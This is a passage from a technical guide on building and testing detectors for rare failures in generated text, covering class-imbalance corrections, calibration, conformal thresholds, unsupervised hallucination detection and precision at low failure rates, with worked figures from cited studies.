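Here p_t is the probability given to the correct label, γ is usually 2 and α is an optional class weight. If the detector gives a good poster a 6% chance of failure, p_t is 0.94 and the factor (1 − p_t)² is 0.0036. A failed poster with the same score has a p_t of 0.06 and a factor of 0.88. The many good posters that are easy to classify therefore contribute almost nothing to the loss, and training concentrates on failures and on good posters that look like failures.

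Focal loss also pulls predicted probabilities towards 50%. At a 6% failure rate, with γ = 2 and no class weights, a detector that gave every output the same failure probability would have the lowest loss at about 26%.

*Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives two versions of logit adjustment, which works on the log-odds. One subtracts τ log π_c from each class's raw score after training, where π_c is the share of class c in the training data and τ sets the strength. The other adds the same term inside the loss, so the model doesn't have to learn how common each class is.

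With two classes, τ = 1 and a 6% failure rate, the first version adds ln(0.94/0.06) = 2.75 to every output's log-odds of failure, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold. According to *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023), the adjustment is ideal for minimising the balanced error rate, which weights each class equally. A developer who cares more about one kind of mistake would want a different shift.

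Combining corrections can overcorrect. If a detector trained on equal numbers of failures and successes also receives the 2.75 shift, an output with a true failure probability of 6% will score 94%. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports this effect on an image dataset with 100 times as many examples of the most common class as of the rarest. Logit adjustment alone gave an accuracy of 47.2%, and adding balanced sampling reduced it to 45.0%. Accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 26.1% to 31.4%, but accuracy on the most common classes fell from 62.4% to 48.7%.

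### Converting scores back to real probabilities

Training on an artificial class ratio makes the probabilities too high, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The odds that an output is a failure are the odds before reading it, multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the output is of failures than of good outputs. If the training data have a failure share of π_t, a well-fitted detector outputs a probability p with

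p/(1 − p) = [π_t/(1 − π_t)] × likelihood ratio

The real probability p* follows the same equation with the real failure rate π in place of π_t. As long as the failures and good outputs in training are typical of their kind, the likelihood ratio is the same in both equations. Dividing one by the other removes it:

p*/(1 − p*) = [p/(1 − p)] × [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − π_t)/π_t]

If a detector is trained on equal numbers of failed and successful outputs, its scores can be corrected by converting them to odds and multiplying by the real odds of failure. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. If 6% of outputs really fail, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.06/0.94 = 0.57, or a probability of about 36%.

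| Score after 50/50 training | Real probability if 6% fail | Real probability if 2% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 36% | 16% |
| 0.94 | 50% | 24% |
| 0.99 | 86% | 67% |

The correction never changes the order of the scores, so a developer who sets the threshold by trying values on held-out data doesn't need it. It matters when the developer calculates the threshold from how harmful misses and false alarms are, or when the system averages the scores with another detector's.

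The same formula works for undersampling, copies and class weights, at least with a model like logistic regression. It does not work for SMOTE, which changes what the failures look like as well as their number. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested this on five public tabular datasets. The paper measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For boosted trees trained with SMOTE, the error was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. Isotonic regression, which learns a rising curve from scores to probabilities on held-out data, reduced it to 0.026. The formula would presumably also fail for posters that a rough detector helped to find, because those failures are not typical either.

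Forests are another exception. In a balanced random forest, each tree leaves out over a third of the failures, which the formula doesn't allow for. The formula was also unreliable for ordinary forests trained on undersampled data when Phelps and colleagues predicted wildfires in Alberta, although in theory it should suit them. They varied two settings that should not have affected the total number of fires forecast, yet the largest corrected forecast was over 40% higher than the smallest. One reason is that the formula magnifies small differences between high scores. In their simulation, the highest scores from two similar forests were 0.984 and 0.952, which the formula changed to 0.649 and 0.373.

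However, a learned correction needs its own failures to train on. Liu set aside 30% of the training data for it, and doing the same for the poster detector would use up about 5 of its 17 failures. A simpler correction is to re-estimate only the constant term, a single number, on the original, unbalanced training data.

### Which methods change the ranking

In logistic regression, changing the class ratio mainly shifts the constant term, so the ranking of the outputs stays nearly the same. Decision tree splits depend on how well they separate the classes, so class weights and duplicated examples can change both the splits and the ranking. These corrections also affect neural networks because they change how training proceeds.

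| Method | Effect on the ranking | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Logit adjustment after training | None | Adds a constant to the log-odds |
| Logit adjustment in the loss | None for logistic regression, possible for neural networks | Raises them |
| Class weights or copied failures | Small for logistic regression, larger for trees and neural networks | Raises them |
| Focal loss | None for an ideal model, possible for real ones | Pulls them towards the middle |
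| Undersampling once | Often slightly worse, because the detector sees fewer good outputs | Raises them |
| Balanced-subsample ensembles | Can change it, usually for the better compared with undersampling once | Raises them |
| SMOTE | Can improve or damage it | Raises them in a way the formula can't undo |

### Six strategies on 41,944 responses

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (October 2026) trained detectors for responses that comply with a malicious request. Their problem was much like this one, with real model outputs and a low failure rate. They gave 6,000 prompts from four public collections to seven open models of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They dropped 56 responses without a clear label, which left 41,944 prompt-response pairs.

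The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked 1,535 of the pairs (3.66%) as harmful. The rate ranged from 1.5% for one Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma. The models mostly failed on different prompts. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, 159 affected only one model and 18 affected all seven. The prompts' own labels were of little use, since 53% of prompts were labelled malicious and the labels matched the judge's verdicts on the responses only about half the time.

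Two people checked the judge on 1,050 pairs, 150 from each model. The judge's verdicts matched the first person's on 95.4% of pairs (κ = 0.83) and the second person's on 92.6% (κ = 0.67). The two people agreed on 92.6% (κ = 0.66). Mishra and colleagues reasonably conclude that the judge is about as consistent as a person.

The "harmful" labels are less certain than these figures suggest. The judge marked 163 of the audited pairs as harmful, and the published totals imply that the first person agreed on 138 of them and the second on 94. By the second person's standard, over 40% of the judge's "harmful" labels in the audit were wrong. Pairs the judge marked as harmful made up 15.5% of the audit, about four times their share of the full dataset. The audit therefore evidently overrepresents harmful responses and can't establish the judge's false-alarm rate on ordinary ones.

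The researchers fine-tuned five classifiers on 29,710 pairs, about 1,090 of them harmful. Two were encoders (a DeBERTa model and Prompt-Guard-2), two were language models built as safety filters (Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard), and the fifth, LAYA, combined an encoder with a small decision component. For each, they tried six strategies:

- ordinary cross-entropy
- a weighted loss
- oversampling
- undersampling
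- weighted oversampling
- focal loss

Simple over- and undersampling raised the share of harmful pairs to 20%, not 50%. For each classifier, the researchers kept the strategy with the highest recall on 5,236 validation pairs, using F1 to choose between strategies whose recall was within 0.02 of each other. They then chose the threshold with the best F1 on the same pairs. The table gives results on 6,998 test pairs, of which about 249 were harmful.

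| Classifier | Strategy chosen | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, with response | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Weighted loss | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.749 | 0.876 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.715 |
| WildGuard (7B) | Oversampling | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.576 | 0.759 |
| DeBERTa | Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.644 | 0.755 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Oversampling | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.613 | 0.751 |

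Four different strategies, including plain training, were each best for at least one model. The study gives no test results for the losing strategies, so we can't conclude from it that each model needs its own correction. Mishra and colleagues write that plain fine-tuning does not work well at this level of imbalance, yet they chose it for DeBERTa, which did about as well as the three classifiers ranked below Llama Guard.

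Luck may also have helped the winners. The validation set had about 190 harmful pairs, so the standard error of a recall near 75% is about 3 points, more than the 2 points that decided a winner. Choosing by recall can also favour strategies that just raise every score, unless the researchers compare all the strategies at the same false-alarm rate.

The results show much more clearly that a low failure rate was no great obstacle to training a detector with about 1,090 failures to learn from. After fine-tuning, Llama Guard caught 88% of harmful responses at its threshold and flagged about 1% of the rest, so roughly three-quarters of its flags were right even though fewer than one response in 25 was harmful. Before fine-tuning on these labels, its AUPRC was only 0.252.

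The researchers also tested each classifier on the beginnings of responses. After 30% of the text, the classifiers reached about 85 to 95% of their full AUPRC, and four of the five had made most of that gain after 10%. A system could therefore stop many harmful responses early, although nobody has run such a monitor from start to finish on this data. Early detection probably works because a model usually either refuses or complies in its first sentence. By contrast, an invented theft might appear in any line of a poster, and a detector can't confirm that a fact is missing until the poster ends.

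### Do the corrections help?

The strongest case against resampling comes from medical statistics. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh et al. (2022) trained logistic regression to recognise malignant ovarian tumours, which 20% of the 3,369 patients had. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE or no resampling. Without resampling, the model caught only about 30% of the malignant tumours at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant cases in the training data, gave about the same recall and false-alarm rate as resampling.

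The corrected models also greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. Referring patients for surgery when these models predicted a risk of 30% or more would have been worse than referring nobody, by a measure that counts the harm of unnecessary treatment.

In simulations, the researchers varied the size of the training set, the number of features and the share of rare cases. None of the three corrections raised the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it, most of all with small training sets, many features and few rare cases. The smallest training sets had about 25 rare cases among 2,500 examples, which is not far from the number of failed posters, 17.

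*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in ten medical datasets and with several kinds of model, including boosted trees, a neural network and TabPFN. The median change in AUROC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. Some drops were much larger. In a study of deaths from heart disease, where about 3% of patients died, SMOTE cut the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.62.

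In one case, undersampling raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 on 3.7 million blood-sugar readings from intensive care, but it lowered the AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.19. Even this gain is therefore doubtful for a developer who cares about precision.

#### The case for resampling

In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) partly defend oversampling. They compared five kinds of oversampling on 73 tabular datasets with seven classifiers. The table gives average F1 for five of the classifiers, with the threshold either left at 0.5 or tuned on validation data.

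| Classifier | Plain, threshold 0.5 | Plain, tuned threshold | Best oversampling, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.188 | 0.303 | 0.411 |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.471 | 0.477 |
| LightGBM | 0.398 | 0.504 | 0.514 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.515 | 0.513 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.532 | 0.529 |

Every classifier does better with oversampling (last column) than in the first column, but tuning the threshold (middle column) gives nearly all of them the same improvement. The comparison even favours oversampling slightly, because the last column gives the best result from five methods for each classifier.

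The small neural network is an exception, and oversampling also improved the AUROC of the weaker classifiers. It did not clearly improve AUROC for XGBoost or CatBoost, and CatBoost without balancing beat every weak classifier with balancing. Elor and Averbuch-Elor therefore recommend oversampling only when the developer can't use a strong classifier, can't change the threshold or already knows settings that work well on similar data. For strong classifiers with a fixed threshold, duplicating minority examples worked as well as SMOTE.

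Those results help explain why the dispute has lasted, since many of the studies that found benefits used weak classifiers and left the threshold at 0.5. The results also matter for detectors on embeddings or activations, where a small neural network is a natural choice. Logistic regression was not among the seven classifiers, and the medical studies suggest that it does not benefit.

Liu reports more favourable results for resampling with tree ensembles. Averaged over five datasets, SMOTE raised AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, and class weights raised it to 0.861 with hardly any harm to calibration. AUPRC barely changed, rising from 0.606 to 0.612 with SMOTE.

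Undersampling damaged calibration the most. On a dataset with 34 rare examples among 2,417, it increased the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set, because a control model trained on a balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. But the control had the same artificial class ratio, so it can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of the small sample. A model trained on equal numbers of each class that never learned to tell them apart would predict about 50% for every example. Since the true rate is 1.4%, its calibration error would be nearly 0.5.

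The two sides disagree less about whether the damage can be repaired. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues fixed most of the overestimation by re-estimating the constant term, and Liu did so with held-out data. Andersen and colleagues summarise a simulation study in which standard methods could not fully repair it. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) objects that some critics of rebalancing never tried recalibration. Unless the ranking has improved, even a perfect repair leaves the classifier no better than plain training would have.

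#### Text encoders

Most of this evidence comes from tabular data, and encoders might behave differently because they learn from small batches. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, fine-tuned BERT to label news articles with any of 103 topics, most of which apply to few articles. They trained each version five times. Their measure of calibration error gives equal weight to cases where the model assigns the topic and cases where it doesn't.

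| Training method | Macro-F1 (± standard deviation) | Calibration error | Calibration error, rare topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67.8 ± 0.8 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Same extra weight for every topic | 68.7 ± 0.4 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Extra weight based on each topic's rarity | 67.2 ± 0.9 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| Oversampling | 68.7 ± 0.4 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Focal loss | 68.7 ± 0.6 | 5.4 | 6.3 |

The best corrections raised F1 by less than one point, and weighting classes by rarity, the standard formula, did worst on both F1 and calibration. Focal loss was the only method that improved calibration. It distorts probabilities by pulling them towards 0.5, which can cancel part of the error because fine-tuned encoders tend to be overconfident.

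Ren, Zhao and Sun trained BERT on three tasks with offensive tweets. In the most unbalanced task, 12% of the examples belonged to the rare class, and macro-F1 was 0.594 with plain training, 0.606 with class weights and 0.596 with focal loss. On another task, focal loss did best and beat plain training by two points. Most of these differences could be due to chance, because each method had only three runs and standard deviations were as high as 0.024. In most cases the corrections made results vary less from run to run, which fits the idea that plain training depends too much on which failures appear in recent batches.

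Neither study tuned a decision threshold for the encoders with plain training, so even the small gains may come from a shift in the scores. None of these encoder studies tested a training set with only a few dozen failures.

### What to try first

The developer should split the data by input before resampling, and resample only the training part. If the developer instead copied each of the 21 failed posters 16 times and then put a random fifth of the data in the test set, almost every failure in the test set would have an exact copy in the training set. A detector that had memorised the 21 posters would appear to catch every failure but would be useless on new ones. Applying SMOTE before the split also leaks information, because it places some training points on lines that lead to test failures. In cross-validation, the developer has to resample the training data separately for each fold.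 The test data should keep their natural failure rate.

With the split in place, a sensible order is:

1. Train on all the data with the ordinary loss, and tune the threshold on held-out data. For logistic regression, add a penalty on large weights.
2. Try class weights, which usually take one setting and discard nothing.
3. For an encoder or adapter, try focal loss, or oversample until about 20% of the training examples are failures so that most batches contain some.
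4. For decision trees with plenty of good outputs, try an ensemble trained on balanced subsamples.
5. Try SMOTE only for a weak classifier on numerical features, such as a small neural network on embeddings, and compare it with plain copies.

The developer should try resampling, class weights and altered losses one at a time and compare them by AUPRC, or by recall at the same false-alarm rate. F1 at a threshold of 0.5 can improve just because a method raises the scores, even if it ranks failures no better. It also helps to repeat each comparison with several random seeds, and to keep plain training unless the gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

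With 21 failures, even a cross-validated AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06, several times the typical effect of these methods. Comparing two methods on the same posters reduces the noise, but probably not enough to detect a gain of 0.01. The developer of the poster game would do better to settle on the first step in advance and use the time to label more posters.

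## Training with no labelled failures

Resampling and class weights don't help a developer who has found no failures. This can easily happen with a good generator. If 2% of outputs fail, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no failures. The developer still has some outputs known to be good, and usually many more outputs that nobody has read. A detector can learn what good outputs look like and flag anything unusual, or it can compare the known good outputs with the unread ones, which probably include some failures.

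### Flagging unusual outputs

One-class classifiers, also called anomaly detectors, train on good outputs alone. A simple one takes the mean μ of the good outputs' features or embeddings and measures how far a new output x lies from it:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, where the covariance matrix Σ again describes how features vary together among good outputs. Suppose the word counts and sentence counts of good posters have a correlation of 0.9. A poster two standard deviations above average on both counts has a distance of only 2.1, because longer posters normally have more sentences. A poster two standard deviations above average in word count and two below in sentence count has a distance of 8.9.

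One layer of DefameLM has 2,048 activations, so Σ has no inverse unless the developer has at least 2,049 posters. It therefore makes sense to compress the activations first or to use a few chosen features. The Mahalanobis distance also treats the good outputs as one cluster. If posters for soldiers and posters for nobles form two separate groups, a strange poster halfway between them would look typical. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by scoring each poster by its distance to, say, the fifth-closest good output.

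Other one-class methods learn a boundary. A one-class support vector machine encloses most of the good outputs. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate an output from the rest. Unusual outputs usually need fewer splits.

### When failures look ordinary

All these methods assume that failures look unusual and good outputs don't. The assumption is wrong for an excellent, original insult, which looks unusual, and for a fluent poster with a missing fact, which doesn't. In the 8-bit poster about the noblewoman that Munk and colleagues reproduce, only the clause "chases the thrill of turmoil" refers to her addiction to political manoeuvring. If the generator had left out that clause, the poster would have failed, but about 100 of its 108 words would have been the same, and its embedding would probably still be well inside the cluster of good posters'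 embeddings.

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested how well a similar assumption holds for answers based on documents. The detector averaged three measures of how much an answer differs from its sources: embedding similarity, the probability that the documents imply each sentence, and the share of words with no close match in the documents. Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinations and counted the good answers that were also flagged.

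| Test data | Source of the failures | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |

Swapped answers are about the wrong subject, so they are easy to detect. ChatGPT's errors stay on the subject and scored 0.33 on average, compared with 0.30 for good answers. The WikiBio result is uncertain because only about 20 of the 238 texts were good.

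GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, caught 67% of the HaluEval failures and wrongly flagged 7% of good answers. Sinha estimates that embedding similarity would wrongly flag about 78% of good answers at the same recall, so the errors were detectable, but not by similarity. Similarity can work on other data. Poey and colleagues used it to build detectors that had an AUROC of about 0.9 on a bank's answers.

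The assumption holds better for some poster failures. Munk and colleagues noticed that quality drops when the input contains names or terms that were rare in the generator's training data. An anomaly detector run on the input could flag these inputs before generation, though it would give every retry of the same input the same score.

To detect missing facts, the developer can choose a feature whose value is unusual when a fact is missing. A poster that omits the diplomatic mission has an ordinary embedding but an unusually low coverage score. The developer knows in advance that low coverage is bad, so the detector can ignore posters with unusually high coverage.

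### Setting the false-alarm rate with good outputs

A distance of 8.9 doesn't tell the developer whether to flag the poster. Good outputs can settle this through a conformal p-value, which compares the new score with the scores of n good outputs that the detector did not train on:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

The system flags the output if p is at or below the chosen false-alarm limit. With a limit of 5% and 339 good posters, the number that passed in the 8-bit evaluation, it flags a new poster when at most 16 calibration scores are at least as extreme, since (1 + 16)/340 = 0.05. If the new poster is good and comes from the same process as the other 339, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 340, so the chance that it ranks among the 17 most extreme is 5%.

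This works for any scoring method, even a bad one. Only the calibration posters need labels, so the developer can fit the mean and covariance on thousands of unread posters, even if about 6% of them are failures.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a developer with one "unlucky" set may get a higher rate for as long as they use it. With 339 calibration posters, the true rate has a 47% chance of being above 5% and could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 7.5%. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. For a single fixed limit, a binomial calculation gives the same kind of assurance if the system flags a poster only when at most 10 calibration scores are at least as extreme as its own. This lowers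 the average false-alarm rate to 3.2%.

Mislabelled calibration posters make the detector too lenient. By the moderate human standard, 20% of 8-bit posters failed, but GPT-4o rejected only about 6%. So at least 15% of the posters that GPT-4o passed, or about 50 of the 339, would be failures by that standard. Even a detector that ranked every failure above every good poster would catch only about a third of the failures that GPT-4o misses, because failures would fill the top 17 places in the calibration set, which determine the threshold. People should check the calibration posters, especially those with the most extreme scores.

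A conformal p-value controls the false-alarm rate but does not measure recall. A detector that scored posters at random would still meet the 5% false-alarm limit. Among 1,000 posters with 60 failures, it would on average flag 47 good posters and catch 3 failures. With the same limit, a detector with 80% recall would catch 48. The developer needs some labelled failures to tell these detectors apart.

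### Combining scores without failures

Without failures, the developer also can't tell which score is best. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, deal with this by giving each score its own conformal p-value and combining them. With K scores, they sort the p-values from smallest to largest and flag the case if, for any j, the j-th smallest satisfies

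p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ (j/K) × α / [(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)]

Here α is the false-alarm limit and ε is a small margin to allow for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores, a 10% limit and no margin, the cut-offs are 1.2, 2.4, 3.6 and 4.8%. One very extreme score or four moderately extreme ones are enough to trigger a flag. The sum in the denominator keeps the rule valid when the scores are correlated.

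They tested the rule with four language models on two sets of questions, CoQA and TriviaQA. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the four scores measured disagreement among the answers in different ways. A question counted as good if at least 18 of the 20 answers overlapped enough with the reference answer. They calibrated on 1,000 good questions and repeated each test with ten random calibration sets. The table gives average recall at a 10% false-alarm rate.

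| Questions and model | Worst single score | Best single score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama 2 13B | 57% | 71% | 71% |
| CoQA, Mistral 7B | 40% | 61% | 57% |
| CoQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 68% | 65% |
| CoQA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 55% | 73% | 68% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 13B | 30% | 85% | 86% |
| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 45% | 85% | 82% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 88% |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 45% | 90% | 91% |

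The combination beat the best single score in only three of the eight cases, but it was never more than about 4 points behind. Lexical similarity was the best single score for two models on CoQA but the worst for all four on TriviaQA. A developer who picked it because of the CoQA results could have lost more than half of the recall on TriviaQA. The combination is therefore most useful for avoiding a bad choice of score.

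The experiment does not test the method's guarantee, because a calibration set of 1,000 is too small for the theorem and the researchers adjusted the cut-offs empirically to reach 10% false alarms. Tripling the calibration set by mixing the two sources usually raised recall slightly, but it lowered recall for Mistral on TriviaQA from 82% to 78%.

The method also judges questions rather than individual answers, and it needs 20 samples per question, which would take too long in the poster game. The developer could apply the same rule to coverage, token probabilities and a distance between embeddings. With four scores, a 5% limit and 339 calibration posters, the strictest cut-off would be 0.6%, so a single score could trigger a flag only if at most one calibration poster had a value as extreme. A larger calibration set would make that cut-off less dependent on one or two unusual posters.

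### Learning from passes and unread outputs

One-class methods learn nothing about failures. A pool of unread outputs contains some, and Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to use it. The developer trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish confirmed passes from unread outputs. Let g(x) be its probability that output x is a confirmed pass, and let c be the share of all passes that people have confirmed. Then

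g(x) = c × p(pass | x), so p(failure | x) = 1 − g(x)/c

The formula assumes that every pass had the same chance of being confirmed, whatever it looks like. Suppose people have confirmed half of the passes, so c = 0.5. A poster with g = 0.5 is then certain to be good, and one with g = 0.4 has a 20% chance of being a failure. To estimate c, the developer can average g over confirmed passes that the classifier did not train on. The estimate is exact only if those posters are unmistakably good.

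Small errors in c matter when failures are rare. If the developer estimated c as 0.53 instead of 0.50, a poster that was certain to pass would appear to have a 5.7% chance of failure, about the same as a random poster's. But dividing by c doesn't change the ranking, so the developer can rank posters by g and set the threshold with a conformal p-value.

The assumption that the labelled passes are a random sample of all passes is hard to satisfy. If people label a random sample of outputs, they find failures as well as passes, and the developer no longer needs this method. Developers are more likely to have only passes when the labels come from another source, such as posters that players liked. Players probably like the funniest posters, not a random selection of good ones, so the classifier would treat dull but acceptable posters as failures.

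Rare failures also have little effect on the unread pool's averages. If 6% of the pool fails, the pool's average on any feature differs from the passes' average by only 6% of the gap between failures and passes. With 339 confirmed passes, the standard error of the estimated gap would be at least 0.9 standard deviations, however large the pool. Two labelled failures would reduce it to 0.7. This calculation covers only averages, and a feature that never occurs in good posters, such as the word "smartphone", could stand out after a few examples.

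### HaloScope and its successors

In *HaloScope*, Du, Xiao and Li (2024) tried to find the failures in an unlabelled pool from the generator's activations. They found the few directions in which the activations varied most around their average. They then scored each output by its squared distance from that average along those directions, giving more weight to the directions with the most variation. They provisionally labelled the high-scoring outputs as hallucinations and trained a small neural network on these labels.

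On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786 for Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on true labels. Du and colleagues still used 100 labelled examples to choose HaloScope's layer, number of directions and cut-off.

Later tests have been less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table gives the AUROC range across four Llama and Qwen models. Perplexity needs no training, while SAPLMA is a supervised neural network that reads activations.

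| Task | Perplexity | HaloScope | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.67–0.76 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Summaries | 0.54–0.64 | 0.52–0.54 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Tool calls | 0.66–0.83 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.86–0.93 |

HaloScope did worse than perplexity on all three tasks, even though this version used training labels to choose its settings. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because OpenHalDet used the last layer by default, while Du and colleagues got their best results from middle layers. A more basic problem is that the directions of greatest variation may be unrelated to failure. For posters, they might reflect the audience or the angle.

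*Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) criticises HaloScope for needing unlabelled data that resembles the outputs it will check. This matters less to a developer who can collect outputs from the product itself. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) reports a newer method that beat the best unsupervised alternative by 3 to 10% in accuracy on three datasets. Asking the model whether a statement is true is a useful baseline for any unsupervised method, and two older methods mostly did worse than it.

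#### How many labels it takes to do better

Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, combined a few labels with unlabelled outputs. Their method runs each finished output through the language model again and adds one learned vector to the activations in an early or middle layer. Training adjusts the vector until good and bad outputs form separate clusters in the last layer. The method then assigns provisional labels to the unlabelled outputs, adds the 128 it is most confident about and trains again. These are AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 labelled examples for TruthfulQA and 64 for the other datasets:

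| Test set | HaloScope | Few labels only | Few labels plus unlabelled outputs | All outputs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.706 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| SciQ | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.886 |
| NQ Open | 0.627 | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.780 |

Training on the few labels alone beat HaloScope on every dataset, and adding the unlabelled outputs raised the score by another 0.03 to 0.05. Eight labels were too few for good results. Like Du and colleagues, the researchers also used 100 labelled examples for validation.

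None of these studies measures how many labelled failures ordinary supervised training needs to outperform methods without labels. Park and colleagues count good and bad examples together. If about half of their 32 TruthfulQA examples were failures, their method needed roughly 16, close to the 17 in the poster training data, but 32 random posters would include only about two. The learned vector was also essential to their method, since comparing outputs with the average good and bad example without it gave an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.54.

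For a new generator, the poster developer could start with a coverage score and a conformal threshold, and have people read the outputs that the detector flags. The failures they confirm would be the first labels for a supervised detector. Because the coverage score would mostly find missing facts, the developer would also include failures from a random sample, which could contain other kinds of failure.

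## Testing a detector on few failures

A detector needs to be tested on labelled outputs that were not used in its training. Its false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure because good outputs are plentiful, but measuring its recall requires failures, which are scarce for testing as well as training.

### Precision at other failure rates

Like precision, the delivered failure rate, which is the share of accepted outputs that are failures, depends on the generator as well as on the detector:

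delivered failure rate = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

For a detector with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the two measures are:

| Failure rate | Precision | Delivered failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 17% |
| 22% | 82% | 5.6% |
| 6% | 51% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |

As the generator improves, the detector's precision falls, even though users receive fewer failures. A fall in precision therefore does not prove that the detector has become worse.

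Researchers often test on equal numbers of failures and good outputs, as in the first row. A precision of 94% on such a test says little about a generator that fails 1% of the time, where about six flags in seven would be wrong. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, give a correction that needs only the counts from the test:

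adjusted precision = aC / (aC + bA), with a = π/π_test and b = (1 − π)/(1 − π_test)

Here C is the number of failures caught, A is the number of false alarms, and π_test is the share of failures in the test set. Suppose the detector flags 80 of 100 failures and 5 of 100 good outputs. For a generator with a 6% failure rate, a is 0.12 and b is 1.88, so the adjusted precision is 9.6/(9.6 + 9.4), or 51%.

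The correction assumes that the failures and good outputs in the test are typical of their kind. It also magnifies errors in the false-alarm rate. Five false alarms in 100 good outputs are compatible with a true rate from 2.2 to 11.2%, which puts the adjusted precision between 31 and 70%, even if the recall is exactly right. With 50 false alarms in 1,000, the precision range narrows to 44–57%.

When a test set has too many good outputs, it is therefore a mistake to discard some to match the real failure rate. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, using an image classifier for a type of lizard that appeared in one picture out of a thousand. To estimate precision at a rate of one in a hundred, they either reweighted the full results or discarded pictures at random until 5,000 were left. Repeating the random discarding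 thirty times gave noticeably different precision-recall curves.

They also proved that if r and f each lie within a known percentage of their estimates, the range of possible precision is no wider, in percentage points, than the larger of the two percentages, whatever the failure rate. With r = 0.6 ± 0.06 and f = 0.001 ± 0.0001, both errors are 10%, so the range is at most 10 points wide. If the error in f grows to 0.0005, or 50%, the range can reach 31 points.

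### When AUROC and AUPRC disagree

In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) trained a logistic regression classifier on TF-IDF word frequencies to detect harmful outputs. On text from Gemma, about 2% of which was harmful, the detector had an AUROC of 0.670 but an AUPRC of only 0.051. On text from distilgpt2, an older model that produces harmful text more often, the figures were 0.702 and 0.180. Luo and Gowda conclude that harmful outputs become harder to detect as models become safer.

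The AUPRC figures are weak evidence for that. At a 2% failure rate, guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.02, so Gemma's 0.051 is about two and a half times that. If both sets contained about 200 outputs, the 16 harmful distilgpt2 outputs were around 8% of its set, and its AUPRC of 0.180 is also a little over twice the level of guessing. The Gemma set had only 4 harmful outputs, which gives its AUROC a standard error of about 0.15, so the Gemma result could be due to chance.

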